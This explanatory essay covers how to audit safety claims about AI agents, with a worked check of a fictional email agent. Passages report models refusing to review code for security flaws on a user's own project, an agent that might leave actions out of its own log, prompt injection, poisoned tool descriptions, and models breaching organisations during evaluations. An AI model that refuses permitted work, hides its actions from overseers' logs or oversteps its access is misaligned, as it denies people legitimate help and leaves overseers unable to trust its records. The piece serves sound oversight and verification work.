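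Measured results are harder to check. According to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, agents with only written safety instructions broke policy 26.67% of the time in an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid. maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure* reports that the toolkit's README gives a rate of 0.00% when software enforces the policy. To refute either figure, someone would have to run the same prompts against the same version and get a different result. They would also need to know the denominator, since 26.67% is both 12 of the 45 adversarial prompts and 16 of all 60. Even if the 45 were a random sample of attacks, a clean record on them would be consistent with a true rate of up to 6%. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) reports that Microsoft says it hasn't yet published an attack benchmark for the enforcement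 layer, so it is unclear what the 0.00% measured.

Nguyen and Husain's own result is easier to challenge. Their system checks the identity and configuration of agents that send requests across organisations, and it raised the share of contained attacks from 43% to 84%. They describe the 14 attack scenarios and report using five models, five variations of each attack and three repetitions. They also disclose that only 11 scenarios ran consistently in every configuration, and that for those the share rose from 40% to 80%.

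A score also needs a baseline. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an example from CatchBench, a benchmark Zhao helped build. The benchmark scores methods for spotting agents with more permissions than they need from 0 to 1, penalising both misses and false alarms. One set of rules scored 0.654, but flagging every agent scored 0.601. On two of the six data sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything.

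An absolute claim is a claim that something never happens. For example, safestclaw (2026), the developer of an assistant called SafestClaw, promises "No prompt injection" in *Blog and other OpenClaw features without a language model*. A single successful injection would refute this. The claim may well be true of the default configuration, which has no language model for a planted instruction to mislead. But according to SourcePulse's *safestclaw*, users can connect one, which removes the reason for believing the claim.

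For an agent that always uses a model, no amount of testing can support such a promise, so a list of limits is more useful. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, or harmful sequences of actions that are each permitted. In its launch announcement, Microsoft called the toolkit the first to "address" all ten risks on a list from the security organisation OWASP. It is unclear what evidence would show that a toolkit fails to "address" a risk.

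### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things before anyone gives a verdict:

1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period it covers
3. the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and that the checker can obtain them
4. the rule for deciding

Zhao adapted the definition of a checkable claim from accountancy, where an auditor asked to examine a company's statement first checks that there are suitable criteria for judging it and that the evidence is obtainable. "Our agent is safe" fails the first check because it gives no criteria for judging safety. People can trust the records used as evidence only as far as they trust whoever wrote them or could change them. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 at the earliest, but Zhao points out that it doesn't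 specify which records settle a given claim.

For a claim that every action met a policy, Zhao's decision rule has three possible verdicts:

```
if the records prove that an action in scope broke the policy:
    return CONTRADICTED
if the records show every action in scope, and each one met the policy:
    return SUPPORTED
otherwise:
    return UNDECIDABLE, and name the missing record
```

The third verdict stops an auditor from treating missing evidence as either a pass or a violation.

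### The email claim

Zhao made up an example to teach the method and did not run an agent. In the example, a firm uses an agent to summarise documents and email them, and the firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends the email. The grant is a permission that names the recipient and includes the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

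The records are the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of the grants it issues, and the mail gateway's log of every external delivery. Zhao then considers five hypothetical states of the evidence.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but doesn't record any emails, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true.

In State B, all three logs have matching entries for one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery of the same file to the same recipient four seconds later. That email met the policy, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March.

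State C contains an email to a press address. The agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm the email in the chat window, but the log lists no grant. A click recorded by the agent itself is not the approval that P-7 requires. The server's log is complete and contains no grant for the email, so the claim is contradicted. Zhao leaves open whether the user wanted to send the email.

In State D, the agent's log again names no grant, but the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. The grant may have existed, so the verdict for this email is undecidable. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate fault.

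In State E, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The verdict for that email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

### Three conditions for agents

An agent often writes the only log of its actions and records its own approvals, so Zhao adds three conditions that the evidence must meet before a claim can count as supported.

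The first is coverage, meaning that the evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation, usually through a record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with grants, and logs them. In the other, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The agent's log is the same in both histories, so an auditor who reads only that log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". The gateway's log distinguishes the two histories because it includes c only if c was sent.

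Authorization is the next condition. Records that the agent doesn't control must show that a person approved both the action and the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the file. Otherwise the same proof applies, because the records would look no different if nobody had approved the action.

The last condition is completeness, which developers often confuse with integrity. Many logs use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain, but leaving an action out of the log from the start does not. Zhao cites *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues, in which a hash chain over a harness's own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

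Zhao's proofs assume that independent writers are always accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. If an agent could log an email it never sent, its own log would not be enough to contradict a claim either. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a gateway that some emails can bypass would still miss violations. Zhao hasn't tested the method on a real agent.

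### SafeClaw's 446 tests

In February 2026, the firm Authensor published a blog post about SafeClaw, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. SafeClaw is the npm package @authensor/safeclaw, version 1.0.0-beta.1, with its source in the GitHub repository AUTHENSOR/SafeClaw. Unrelated projects with similar names include linuxdevel's coding assistant, SafestClaw (which SourcePulse also calls SafeClaw), and the OpenClaw add-on in Pkg Stats' *openclaw-safeclaw-plugin*. Authensor has since retired the product and now audits AI evaluations, including a free "claim check" of one published number.

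Authensor's *How We Got to 446 Tests* reports 446 tests in 24 files, up from 118 nine days earlier, and concludes that "every safety-critical code path in the system has been verified". Another Authensor page describes the same tests as "covering every policy evaluation path". Authensor's *SafeClaw Security Model* goes beyond coverage to an absolute claim, stating that there is "no failure mode that results in an unintended ALLOW" and that the test suite verifies this.

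The sentence about safety-critical paths isn't auditable under Zhao's definition. Authensor names a version and invites readers to run the tests, so readers can obtain one record. But the post doesn't list the safety-critical paths, define "verified", or give coverage figures showing which paths ran.

The post does support the smaller conclusion that Authensor's developers would probably notice if a later change broke a refusal that they test. They pair tests of allowed actions with tests of denied ones, check the specific reason for a refusal, add a test for each security fix and run the suite on every change. Many projects lack this safeguard.

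Authensor says that it never mocks the safety-critical path and uses mocks only for outside services, namely its hosted control plane. But Authensor's *SafeClaw Architecture* (2026) and *Introducing SafeClaw 1.0 Beta* both describe the control plane as the component that checks each action against the policy. If that is accurate, the gateway tests, like the earlier test with a mocked policy, don't show that the policy's answers are correct. Other tests run a local policy engine on real rules, but the post doesn't establish that the hosted service uses the same code. The security model, however, describes evaluation as entirely local. The two descriptions can't both be true of the same version, and whether the tests reach the code that makes the decisions depends on which is correct.

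The architecture post also describes an exception that the absolute claim omits. The gateway denies an action if the control plane is unreachable and the cache holds no earlier decision to allow it. When the cache does hold one, the action presumably goes ahead, even if the user has since tightened the policy.

Authensor could have made a claim like this instead:

| Element | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
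| Policy and version | In version 1.0.0-beta.1, the gateway refuses a call when the control plane is unreachable, returns an error or times out, unless the call is a safe read or the cache holds a decision to allow it |
| Scope | Every tool that the classifier lists by name. The claim excludes tools from MCP servers, the control plane's own decisions and calls that bypass the gateway |
| Records and writers | The test log and the gateway's branch coverage, which the continuous-integration service writes, and a rerun of the same version by the reader |
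| Decision rule | Contradicted if a call in scope runs under one of these failures. Supported if a passing test checks every combination of tool and failure and confirms that the tool didn't run, and the tests reach every branch of the gateway's decision. Otherwise undecidable |

If the classifier listed ten tools, 30 tests would cover the combinations, and the manager would learn more about this rule from them than from the total of 446. A reader would still have to confirm from the code that the gateway treats all other arguments of a tool alike. Whether the classifier recognises safe reads correctly needs a separate claim, since shell commands can take unlimited forms.

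Authensor's claim about its log has a similar problem. Its architecture post describes a hash chain as providing "cryptographic proof of your agent's complete action history". The chain can reveal changes to single entries, but it doesn't prove that the history is complete. Someone able to rewrite the whole file could also recompute every hash, and nobody could detect this unless another party held a copy. According to the security model, the control plane receives the hashes, which would help.

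### Test results and task success in separate columns

A reader who sees "100%" beside a test suite and "47%" beside a benchmark may think the two scores are on the same scale. Creadore recommends never putting test counts in the same column as task success. He arranges his evidence about Praxa in a matrix. Each row is a part of the system at a named revision, and each column is a kind of evidence, from written rules through local tests and live-model trials to production use. A result in one row doesn't count as evidence for another.

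His own figures show why this matters:

| Result | What it counts | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1,027 of 1,027 | Unit tests that passed on one revision of the code | How well the agent does its tasks |
| 363 of 363 | Source files that the coverage tool tracked | That tests ran all the code (they ran about 71% of the lines) |
| 17 of 36 | Trials in which an agent completed a command-line task | Anything about the revision that passed the unit tests, because the trials used an earlier one |
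| 180 of 180 | Trials of an artificial coordination test, 30 of them with a model | How the agent performs in production |

In a test of a "reliability layer", which adds planning, self-checking and the ability to undo changes, the agent completed 17 of 36 trials with the layer and 17 without it. It used 37% more input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) with the layer. Unit tests could confirm that the undo function works as written without revealing that the layer as a whole didn't help the agent complete more trials.

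Creadore also gives each evaluation a "claim ceiling", the most that anyone should conclude from it. For a set of 80 prepared injection cases, the ceiling is that the policy behaved as tested, not that it would survive a live attack. He has planned a live test with 420 attack scenarios but hasn't run any of them. His unit-test result is only partly checkable by Zhao's definition, because he ran the tests himself, published no transcripts of individual tests and restricts access to the code.

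### Tests inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer breaks a main claim down into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Zhao, who cites *Safety Cases* (2024) by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, draws the contrast that a developer argues a safety case, whereas a third party checks an auditable claim against records. The two fit together, because the smaller claims in a safety case can each be auditable. For the attachment rule, the argument might look like this:

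```
Claim: the agent never emails a file from outside the project folder

  Every tool that can send a file calls may_send
      evidence: a reading of the code, an integration test for each tool
  may_send refuses every path outside the folder
      evidence: a proof, unit tests
  full_path finds the same location as the operating system
      evidence: a comparison on thousands of generated paths
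  The manager runs the version that the developer tested
      evidence: matching hashes in the release and the test log
```

A thousand more unit tests of `may_send` would strengthen only one of these smaller claims, and the main claim needs all four. Laying out the argument also shows when a step has no evidence, which a reader couldn't see from a single total of passing tests.

Testing can't establish the last step, which is the fifth premise of the argument from passing tests. Zhao treats it as a separate claim, "the deployed agent is the one we documented." To settle it, an auditor needs records of real runs that identify the model, the tool descriptions and each control, such as the approval step. These identifiers must match the versions in use. A hash of the code alone wouldn't show that the provider had silently updated the model.

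### The cost of a precise claim

One can object that this precision takes a lot of resources. An independent record needs a second system to write it, storage, and rules about who may read it, because the record contains information about people. Claims tied to a version also go out of date. SafeClaw, for example, went from its first release to 1.0.0-beta.1 in twelve days.

The result may also seem less useful. Zhao's March claim excludes emails without attachments, counts one approval for a whole batch and applies to one version of one policy. A buyer who wants to know whether people approve the agent's emails might feel she learned more from the firm's original sentence.

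But the original sentence gave the buyer little to rely on. The firm could have counted the click in State C as approval, and she would have found out only after the email had gone to the press. With the narrow claim, she can see that emails without attachments aren't covered and ask for a claim about those too. Zhao also defends batch approval, arguing that people who must approve each action separately may start to do so automatically.

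Making a claim checkable also sometimes takes less work than it seems. Writing down a scope and a decision rule takes little time, and a project that already runs its tests on every change can publish the log and coverage report with each release. Live-model evaluations are much more expensive to repeat, so a developer may have to let those claims lapse between major versions. Zhao proposes measuring the time per check but hasn't done so, and nobody yet knows how long a typical check takes. Some claims can't be checked this way with any amount of effort. For example, no set of log fields can determine whether an email "discloses no identifying information", because that depends on what the text means.

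A harder problem is that developers choose which claims to publish. The email agent's developer could publish thirty well-supported claims about `may_send` and never mention that it lets Birch's quote go to Alder. The manager therefore does better to start from her own list of things that must not happen and ask the developer which claim covers each one.

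## How to check a claim against source code and tests

Suppose the manager's list begins with "no file from outside the project folder leaves with a message", and the email agent's README contains the line "the agent can only attach files from the project folder". The agent's code is public, so a programmer working for her can check that claim without the developer's help.

The fifth premise of the argument from passing tests, that what was tested is what is deployed, matters from the start of this check because the README line, the source code, the test results and the program on the manager's computer can each come from a different version. A developer might write the README line for release 1.0, run the tests on this morning's code and leave last month's package on the download page. The checker has to choose one version and make every finding about that version.

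She also has to turn the line into an auditable claim, with a version, a scope, records and a rule for deciding whether it holds. She writes, "In release 2.3.0 with its default settings, no message leaves with an attached file from outside the project folder, whatever the model outputs." Like the attachment rule in `may_send`, this claim doesn't cover text copied into the body of an email. She can check it with scripted models instead of paying for live runs. The release and her findings are fictional, like the agent, but the other projects and studies below are real.

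### The repository and the commit

A project's name isn't always enough to find its code. At least two AI assistants are called IronClaw, one from the company NEAR AI and a smaller one from the GitHub user JoasASantos. ClawDocs' *Lightweight Variants* (2026), a guide to OpenClaw's rivals, lists about 12,700 stars for NEAR AI's project and 83 for the other. It warns that a claim of "13-layer, 432+ security tests" that used to circulate came from the smaller project, not NEAR AI's.

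The two READMEs confirm this. Ecosyste.ms' *IronClaw* (2026), a directory entry with a copy of the smaller project's README, lists 13 security layers and "432+ tests (336 unit + 96 integration)". NEAR AI's *IronClaw*, the larger project's README, does not give a test count. ClawDocs links the figure to the right repository but repeats a mistake in the wording, because the 432 tests are the project's whole suite, including tests of model providers and messaging channels. The README doesn't give the number that concern security. Anyone who credited the figure to NEAR AI was relying on the tests of a different program. Its owner last changed it on 18 February 2026, about 70 minutes after creating the repository.

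Even in the right repository, a test count may come from a different commit. The README for ZeroClaw (2026), another assistant, advertised 502 tests at one commit and 629 at another. A comparison in the README for the smaller IronClaw lists about 80 tests for ZeroClaw.

The checker finds the tag for release 2.3.0 and writes down the full hash of the commit it points to. The developer can later move the tag to another commit, but any change to a commit changes its hash. Recording the hash lets anyone who repeats her work read the same code, though it proves nothing about attachments.

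Sometimes the evidence for a claim isn't available. OpenClaw's *Formal verification* describes mathematical models of the program's security rules, which a tool checks for violations. OpenClaw keeps the models in a separate repository, but the page notes that GitHub returned "Repository not found" for it. The page also warns that the models don't cover the full program, that the code can drift from them, and that the tool explores only a limited number of states. Without the repository, an outsider can't find out which version of OpenClaw the models describe, so a claim that rests on them can't be confirmed or refuted for now.

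### From the written rule to the line of code

The next step is to find the enforcement point, the place where the code allows or refuses the action. It is safest to start from the effect, so the checker finds the line that hands a message to the mail server and reads backwards to see which conditions must hold before that line runs. In release 2.3.0, she finds that the code for `send_email` calls `may_send` and stops if it returns REFUSE. If she had started from the README and searched for a function with a suitable name, she would also have found `may_send`, but she wouldn't know whether anything calls it.

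*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) found this fault in the official software kits for MCP, a standard for tool servers. The paper divided the June 2025 MCP specification into 275 clauses and looked for each one in the kits for ten programming languages. One clause recommends that a server notify the agent's side when its list of tools changes, if it has declared that it can. The TypeScript kit does this. The Python kit has a function named `send_tool_list_changed`, but the function that adds a tool never calls it.

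The method had three stages:

1. A parser reduced each kit to a list of its functions and a list of its function calls, with the conditions under which each call happens.
2. For each clause, a language model proposed search terms, looked them up in the lists, read only the matching pieces of code, and gave a verdict with a confidence score.
3. If the confidence was too low, the model tried new search terms. After a set number of rounds it fell back on searching the whole kit.

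Yang and colleagues report 1,270 missing clauses out of 2,750 combinations of clause and kit. The total is probably about nine too high, because the row for the PHP kit lists 73 clauses present and 211 missing, which adds up to 284 instead of 275. Their text gives 202 missing, which would make the sum correct.

They blame the gaps mainly on the specification, which has only 59 unconditional requirements, so developers feel free to skip the other clauses. Their counts don't support this very well, because the kits lacked the unconditional requirements about as often (275 of 590 cases, or 47%) as the optional and conditional clauses (about 46%).

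Three experts then checked 20 "missing" and 20 "present" verdicts for each kit by hand. Of the 200 "missing" verdicts, 28 were wrong, as were 27 of the 200 "present" ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so it is a fair estimate that the kits lack close to half of the clauses. But about one in seven verdicts was wrong, including 7 of the 20 "missing" verdicts for the Python kit. The analysis cost about 20 cents per clause and kit, so it is a cheap way to find places in the code worth reading.

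The study also shows that a function may check less than its name suggests. The specification forbids clients from sending a server any access token (a digital pass) that the server's own authorization service didn't issue. The Python kit had a function named `is_token_valid`, which checked that a token existed and hadn't expired, but not who had issued it. The checker therefore reads the body of `may_send` and the bodies of `inside` and `full_path`, which `may_send` depends on.

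### Every route to the action

A correct check on one code path proves little if other paths lead to the same action. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the name "complete mediation" to the principle that a system must check every access to every protected object. This principle matches Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor.

A single gap can have serious consequences. getcommit.dev's *MCP's Security Crisis Is Architectural, Not Accidental*, a post on a vendor's blog, describes one in nginx-ui, a web interface for managing web servers. nginx-ui accepted requests from agents at two addresses. One required a login and a permitted network location. The other required only the permitted location, and an empty list of locations allowed them all. The developers had left out one call to the login check, and the repair took 27 characters of code.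 By getcommit.dev's count, 2,600 servers were exposed before it came out. A unit test of the login check would have passed, because the check itself worked.

To find the routes, the checker searches the code for every line that uses the mail library, opens a network connection or starts another program. Release 2.3.0 has more tools than the agent started with, and she ends up with this list:

| Route | Where the file comes from | Does it pass `may_send`? |
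|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | A path in the model's tool call | Yes |
| `reply` | A path in the model's tool call, which it passes on to `send_email` | Yes |
| `forward_email` | The attachments of a received message | No |
| `create_invitation` | A path in the model's tool call | No |
| Outbox, which resends a message after a network fault | A path saved earlier, which it opens again | Only before the first attempt |
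| Third-party tool servers | Anything the server can read | No |

The "no" beside `create_invitation` is a strong lead, but it doesn't contradict the claim yet, since later code might still stop the file. The "no" beside `forward_email` makes the README line false only if the line is taken literally. A forwarded attachment comes from the mailbox, not the project folder, but the developer probably didn't have forwarding in mind. The outbox has the fault described earlier, where a file changes between the check and the send.

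If every row had a "yes", the claim would be much stronger, but it would still depend on the list being complete. Reading the code can miss a route that the program builds while it runs. Agents often build routes this way because they look up tools by name in a table. The checker can print that table from a running copy and compare it with her list.

### Declared and actual capabilities

The last row of the table covers code that the email agent's developer didn't write. A tool server usually comes with descriptions of its tools, and some have a permission manifest of the kind AgentBound uses. An audit can examine what the server is actually able to do.

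*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a program for this, mcp-sec-audit. Its static scan searches the server's code and tool descriptions for patterns such as a command that opens a file for writing. Its dynamic test runs the server in a container, sends it hostile inputs and records which files, programs and network connections it uses. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the static scan found risky capabilities in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it can't analyse JavaScript. The dynamic test flagged all nine. A static scan that finds nothing in a JavaScript server is therefore no evidence that the server is harmless.

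The nine-out-of-nine result also calls for some caution. Five of the servers got the same risk score of 60.7 despite problems as different as outdated packages and a misleading name, so the score may reflect something they have in common, such as the way they start up. The set contained no harmless servers, so the dynamic test's false alarm rate is unknown. Huang and colleagues also report a 100% detection rate on 491 poisoned tool descriptions, but that rate covers only the descriptions with the signs the program looks for. The program flagged 367 of the 491, or 75%.

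mcp-sec-audit lists capabilities and leaves the comparison with the declared ones to its user. AgentTrust makes that comparison for whole agents. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) explains that it starts from an agent card, a document in which an agent's developer declares its skills so that other agents can delegate work to it. AgentTrust generates three sorts of request from the card. For an agent that looks up current weather, they might be the weather in Paris, a request to schedule a meeting, and a near miss such as last winter's snowfall in Boston. A language model grades each reply from 0 to 1. If the tester has access to the agent's internals, AgentTrust also examines which tools the agent called.

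Records of tool calls can override the grade given to an agent's text. If the agent politely declines to schedule a meeting but has called a tool that matches none of its declared skills, its entire trust score drops to zero. If it used a declared tool for a request outside its scope, that reply loses half its grade. A tester without access to the agent's internals can grade only the text, so the polite refusal scores well.

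Red Hat publishes no error rates for AgentTrust and acknowledges that the grading model may share weaknesses with the agent it grades. The method covers only single exchanges, and it has trouble with agents that have dozens of tools, some of them rarely used. For the email agent, it could reveal that the invitation tool is missing from the agent card. It wouldn't reveal that the tool skips `may_send`, because the skip depends on which file the model names.

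### Default settings

`may_send` compares each path with `policy.project_folder`, so the checker has to find out where that value comes from. In release 2.3.0, the installer asks for a folder and uses the user's entire home folder if they press Enter without typing anything. The claim would then be true but useless, because the payroll would be inside the "project folder".

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a system deny access unless a rule permits it. An email agent built that way would refuse every attachment until the user chose a folder. The empty list in nginx-ui instead allowed access by default.

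Default settings also determine which code runs. In a May 2026 copy of its README, NEAR AI described a new engine for IronClaw that ran only if the user set the variable `ENGINE_V2`. Otherwise, IronClaw ran the older agent loop. At that time, a test of the new engine would have established nothing about a default installation, even though the same commit contained both engines.

The checker also confirms that the invitation tool is on by default. These findings apply to a fresh installation. The manager may have changed her settings since, so she has to look them up on her own computer.

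### Running the tests and breaking the rule

The checker now runs the project's test suite on the chosen commit in a disposable container. Suppose 212 tests pass, none fail and nine are skipped. The skipped tests need a real mail server, so the total in the README includes nine tests that checked nothing in this run. She also searches the test files for places where a mock replaces `may_send`, `full_path` or the policy. The outbox tests do this with a mock that always returns ALLOW, so they provide no evidence about which files the outbox sends.

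Some projects make it easier to check claims against their tests. The documentation of RavenClaws, an agent written in Rust, separates 507 unit tests, which run anywhere and use mocked model providers, from 114 checks that need live services such as Docker. An outsider can then tell which results she can reproduce in a few minutes.

Next she changes the code so that the rule no longer holds, and runs the suite again. Unlike a mutation score, this takes only a few faults, all in the rule she is checking:

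| Change to the code | Tests that fail | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| `may_send` always returns ALLOW | Unit tests of `may_send` and one integration test | The suite would detect the loss of the rule |
| The main loop ignores the answer from `may_send` | The same integration test | One test establishes that a refusal stops the message |
| `full_path` handles `..` but no longer follows links to other folders | None | No test covers a link that leads out of the project folder |

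The unmodified `full_path` may follow links correctly, but the last row shows that the tests are no evidence of this, and a later release could break it without any test failing. If no test had failed after the first change either, the 212 passing tests would be no evidence for any part of the rule.

OpenClaw does something similar with its formal models. Many of them have a deliberately faulty version in which the checking tool must find a violation.

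### A test that would break the claim

So far the checker has a suspicion about invitations, which she can test directly. She creates a dummy payroll file outside the project folder and writes this:

```
test "an invitation carries no file from outside the folder":
    model = scripted_model([
              create_invitation(to: alder,
                attachments: ["/work/private/payroll.xlsx"]),
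              "The invitation is on its way." ])
    mail  = fake_mail_server()
    agent = Agent(model, mail, default_policy)

    agent.run("Invite Alder to a meeting")

    for message in mail.sent:
        assert message.attachments is empty
```

To check that such a test can fail for the right reason, she first runs it with `send_email` in place of `create_invitation`. It passes on the original code and fails when `may_send` always returns ALLOW, so the fake mail server records attachments. Then she runs the invitation version on the original code. It fails, and the dummy payroll is in the fake server's records.

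The failed test disproves the claim, which covers every output, even though a real model might never produce this call. A pass would have shown only that this file doesn't leave by this route. She would then have gone on to the other rows of her list and to awkward paths, such as a link inside the project folder that leads to the payroll.

A finding like this should go to the developer privately before anyone publishes it. The report should include the test, because a maintainer can run a failing test in a minute but may need a day to refute a paragraph of technical prose. Maintainers receive many reports that turn out to be wrong. OpenClaw counted 1,309 security advisories filed between 10 January and 30 April 2026, and had closed 746 of them (57%) as invalid. OpenClaw compares this with the experience of curl, a widely used data transfer program, which ended its bug bounty in January after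 receiving many reports that sounded technical but contained nothing exploitable.

### The released package

The manager runs a package that someone built from the source code, or from something like it, and the difference can matter. In March 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. The build script that activated the backdoor was in the project's release archives but not in its public repository, so reading every line of the repository would not have revealed that script.

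A package in a language such as Python or JavaScript is mostly readable text, so the checker can unpack it and compare each file with the chosen commit. A few differences are normal, such as a generated version number. If the package has a code file that the repository lacks, she has to read that file before she can rely on any of her earlier findings.

A compiled program is harder to compare because nobody can easily read it. The best solution is a reproducible build, where anybody who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The checker can then compile release 2.3.0 herself and compare her file's hash with the published file's. Many builds aren't reproducible, often for mundane reasons, such as the compiler writing the date or folder name into the file or processing the source files in a different order each time. If the hashes differ, she can't tell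 from that alone whether the cause is something harmless, like a date, or a backdoor.

Some package registries offer build provenance instead, a signed record from the build service of the commit and instructions that produced the package. Checking it takes seconds and would reveal that a developer had built 2.3.0 from a different commit. The record is reliable only if the build service's operator is honest and the service hasn't been compromised, and it is not evidence that the code in the commit is good.

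Packages also depend on other people's code. If the installer fetches the latest version of each library, two users who install release 2.3.0 a month apart may get different library code. A project can prevent this by listing the exact version and hash of every library, and the checker should confirm that the installer uses that list.

### Recording the verdict

The checker's record can be short:

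| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In release 2.3.0 with default settings, no message leaves with an attached file from outside the project folder, whatever the model outputs |
| Software | The commit hash, the package hash and a copy of the default settings |
| Evidence | The test with the invitation, and the fake mail server's record of the dummy payroll |
| Verdict | Contradicted |
| Other findings | The outbox reopens files without a new check. The installer can set the home folder as the project folder. No test covers links |
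| Not checked | Third-party tool servers |

Even if the invitation tool had called `may_send`, the verdict wouldn't automatically have been "supported". The outbox would still have needed a test, and so would forwarded attachments, unless the developer excluded them from the claim. The claim would also have been undecidable for anyone who installs a tool server. The developer could easily reword it to "the agent's own email and calendar tools attach only files from the folder you choose during installation". That claim might well hold once the developer repairs the invitation tool and the outbox.

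The verdict applies only to the version checked. To update it for release 2.4.0, the checker can read the changes between the two commits, looking for new lines that reach the mail server, reintroduce her deliberate faults and rerun her own test. If the developer adds that test to the project's suite, the suite will check the invitation route on every later change.

### Language models as checkers

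These checks take hours, so a programmer could instead give the repository to a language model and ask whether the README is true. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well that works for a similar job. The study began with 188 repositories from an automated research system, each of which should have contained a research report and the code behind it, but only 96 could be checked. Of the rest, 79 needed a dataset or trained model that was unavailable, and 13 lacked the code or the report.

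The researchers examined the 96 by hand, using three Claude models to suggest possible problems, and found that the code didn't match the report in 28 of them. They then tested three automated checkers, all running on GPT-5.4: Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent; ReAgent, the researchers' own tool; and Static-Audit, which they adapted from a tool other researchers designed to find flaws in automated research. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

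| Checker | Mismatches found, of 28 | False alarms, of 68 sound repositories | All verdicts right, of 96 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | Not applicable, since it doesn't run code |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 34 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 68 |

Static-Audit found every mismatch because it flagged nearly everything. Codex judged correctly whether code and report agreed for 40 of 96 repositories, while calling all 96 sound without opening them would have been correct for 68. ReAgent was correct for 75. Its advantage over Codex seems to come from first turning each statement in the report into a structured claim, with its dataset, settings and reported result, and then looking for the corresponding code. Shen and colleagues designed both the tool and the benchmark, and research code differs from security code, so the figures are only a rough guide to how a model would do on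 the email agent.

ReAgent reads the code and runs it, and the study shows why a checker needs to do both. Of the 96 repositories, 33 reproduced the numbers in their reports when run, but in eight of those 33 the code did something other than what the report described. ReAgent found seven of the eight mismatches by reading the code. In another repository, the file that should have held a trained model contained a web page, so nobody could repeat the main experiment. ReAgent classified that result as "blocked", a category similar to the verdict "undecidable", rather than as a contradiction.

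A model's misses are more serious than its false alarms. If it wrongly reports that `create_invitation` skips the check, the checker reads twenty lines and dismisses the alarm, but if it overlooks an unguarded route, she has no reason to look there. The models in the MCP study missed about 13% of the absent clauses in the hand-checked sample. At that rate, and assuming independent misses, a model looking for three unguarded routes would overlook at least one about a third of the time. It helps to ask for the file and line behind every verdict, including every "yes", because a model that has read the README may just repeat it.

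Some models refuse to review code for security flaws. The newsletter piece *Open models, open harnesses, open security* reports that Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to do this for the writer's own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other proposed switching to a less capable model. Developers presumably add such safeguards because a request to find holes in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker.

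### Code that an outsider can't read

Most of the procedure depends on having the source code and the package. Many tool servers run on their publisher's computers, and the agent uses them remotely. The publisher may post the source code, but a user can't compare it with what is running, and the publisher can change the running version at any time.

It is unclear how common this is. Infosecurity Magazine reports on a study by the security company Ox Security, which examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. According to the article, 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled, so nobody else could verify the code. It then reports that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox observed. That can't mean 82% of all MCP servers, so it must refer to the servers Ox had flagged as suspicious, and the 67% may well refer to the same group. If so,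 the share among ordinary servers could be much higher or lower. The article also reports that Ox could identify the owner of the source code for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry.

With a closed-source agent, the checker can still try to make the agent violate the claim. She installs it in a container with dummy files and her own mail server, gives it tasks that might lead it to send the payroll, and checks what arrives. If the program lets users choose the model's address, she can also connect it to a scripted model and try any tool call she likes. A dummy payroll in the mailbox contradicts the claim as firmly as it would for an open-source agent, but an empty mailbox is weak evidence because she can't list the routes she hasn't tried.

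Settings can also change after the check. Some programs fetch part of their configuration from the developer's server each time they start, so their behaviour can change even if the package hash doesn't. Users also change settings, often to get rid of an annoying prompt. Expert teams make configuration mistakes too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

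The manager can rely less on all of this by running the agent under a separate user account on her computer, with the operating system giving that account access to the project folder but to none of her other files. `create_invitation` would then fail to open the payroll file, whatever the agent's version or settings. She can check this without reading any code by logging in to the account and trying to open the file.
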